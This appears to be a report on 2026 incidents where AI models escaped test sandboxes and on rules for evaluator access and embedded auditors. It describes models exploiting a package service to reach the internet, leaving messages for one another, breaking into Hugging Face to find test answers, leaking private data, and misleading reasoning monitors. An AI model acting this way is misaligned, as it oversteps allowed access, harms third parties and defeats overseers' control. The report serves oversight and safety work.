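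In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, mainly because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An instruction to the model is therefore a useful addition to the model boundary but can't replace a closed network connection.

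METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to the transcripts and permission to interview staff. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress press Anthropic for a complete timeline and METR's full findings.

Testers cannot always close the connection. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's own testing. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. When the connection is open, containing the model depends on rules about which systems it may touch and on someone watching closely enough to stop it.

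### The escape from OpenAI's environment

OpenAI ran the evaluation that led to its July incident, and no outside firm hosted it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes hacking tests of several models with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. The sandboxes could reach one internal service, which installed software packages and could connect to the internet.

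The models exploited flaws in that service to get online. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although each was meant to work alone. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for solutions to their test.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw a model using the improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the security team rebuilt the service after an outage and restarted the tests. The models were online again by July 8. OpenAI did not connect its models to the breach until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

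At Anthropic the connection was open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had to force their way through. OpenAI controlled every setting and log, but the incident still happened because the people who saw the early signs and the people who handled the outage did not connect the two. A developer that hosts a test in-house can stop it, but someone still has to recognise that it should be stopped.

The choice of tasks also contributed, because a model that cannot find a legitimate solution and doesn't give up has more reason to look for an illegitimate one. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the models discussed on their message board during the incident.

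The incident also shows how one boundary can fail because of the other. Most of the models involved had already worked out the correct flag from public information about the test, so their results were weak evidence of their hacking ability. Some also copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, so the files leaked without a person stealing them.

### New rules for test environments

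Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to those rules.

By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model's interface. The keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox, where the model can't take them. The evaluator checks these settings before every evaluation, and has the model look for ways out while people supervise. The evaluator also confirms that each task has a solution. The prompt must list the permitted targets and state limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet" rather than "there is no internet access". During the run, a monitor configured with these limits checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model breaks a limit.

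All of these rules can work remotely, but most depend on the firm to carry them out. A developer could check the most important one itself with a small program that runs in the firm's sandbox and tries to contact a server the developer owns. If the message arrives, the sandbox is online. This check would have caught a connection left open by mistake, as at Irregular, before the first test. It would have missed the route OpenAI's models found, because that route required unknown flaws.

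OpenAI introduced more isolated sandboxes and now requires software to read its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

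However, monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught the behaviour. A network log is a valuable second check because a model's explanation cannot change which address the model contacted.

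### How much access evaluators need

These failures are a reason to isolate evaluators, but evaluators working under tight restrictions can miss a danger. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators sufficient access, information and time, though the Code does not define how much is sufficient. Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards.

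Hurel and colleagues report that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) found no consensus on the minimum level of access for outside evaluators. They also describe three access levels from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, January 2026). These levels follow the division into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but also cover what the evaluator learns about the model.

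At the first level, evaluators get only basic documents. At the second, they can fine-tune the model and read about its training and safety measures. At the third, they also see the training data and the developer's internal findings.

The information an evaluator receives can matter as much as her access to the model. Suppose a model refuses every question about making a poison. An evaluator at the first level can try different wordings, but if they all fail, she doesn't know whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing would help her find out. If she also learns that the developer removed most of the relevant chemistry from the training data, she can interpret the model's failures with more confidence.

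The second level seems a sensible default for tests of dangerous abilities, since fine-tuning can run on the server without the weights leaving it. The first level may be enough for an evaluator who is only testing whether a safeguard blocks ordinary misuse.

### Guarded rooms and the developer's office

Some studies need more access than a remote interface offers. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that restricting auditors to prompts and answers would prevent leaks but make their audits shallow. They also say studying a model's internals is almost impossible without access to gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the result. A carefully designed interface could return some of this information, so the trade-off between preventing leaks and auditing in depth is less sharp than they suggest.

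They propose full access to the model inside guarded rooms like those intelligence agencies use. One of their examples is a model from the French developer Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Mistral had reportedly shared the whole model with a few companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. They acknowledge that the recipients were business partners, not auditors, but the weights were equally exposed.

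Volkov and colleagues suggest placing the rooms in universities and cities with many AI companies, so that auditors have less far to travel. They leave open whether working in the rooms would make auditors 20 percent less productive or ten times less. A three-week evaluation would take under four weeks in the first case and thirty in the second, so whether the idea is practical before a release depends on the size of the slowdown. The rooms would also need enough computing power to run the model, or a protected link to it.

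Their milder alternative is a laptop with no usable ports and just enough software to log in and connect to the developer's system. The auditor can work from home, with much the same protection as a remote desktop gives.

A developer can also invite evaluators to its own office. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

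When outside evaluators work in a company's office, confidential transcripts stay in the building, but the company also chooses what the evaluators see. According to METR (2026), the investigators noted gaps in the records they had received, and OpenAI then supplied a fuller set in mid-August. They noticed the gaps partly because they knew what complete records should contain, and a less experienced team might have drawn its conclusions from the first set.

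### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. An embedded evaluator stays for months and can watch how a model develops and question the people who train it.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Their concern seems reasonable, since a consultancy that publishes a harsh report may lose its other business with the company as well as the evaluation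 contract.

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received the same kind of access. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

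METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Freedom to publish therefore increases with access.

A developer can apply almost the same security controls to an embedded evaluator as to an employee. It can check her laptop, limit her account and log what she opens, and these controls still work if she takes the laptop home. The exclusions also limit what she could leak. But the developer may learn too early from the logs what she is investigating. She could keep her notes and drafts on her own organisation's computer, as long as she copies no confidential material into them. The developer could also let only its security staff see her activity.

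Employees also need to know what they may tell outside evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reposts a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes their account. A written list of what staff may share, and with which evaluators, would protect both the information and the people who pass it on.

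OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Depending on the study, they can use unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether its safeguards would detect this.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that access tailored to each study falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Tailored access is easier to justify on security grounds because it follows the principle of least privilege. But the developer has to decide in advance what is relevant, and evaluators looking for hidden problems often can't know what is relevant until they have found one.

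Apollo's terms also allow it to publish something an employee said in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it gives evaluators a strong reason to ask for the underlying records as well as the interview.
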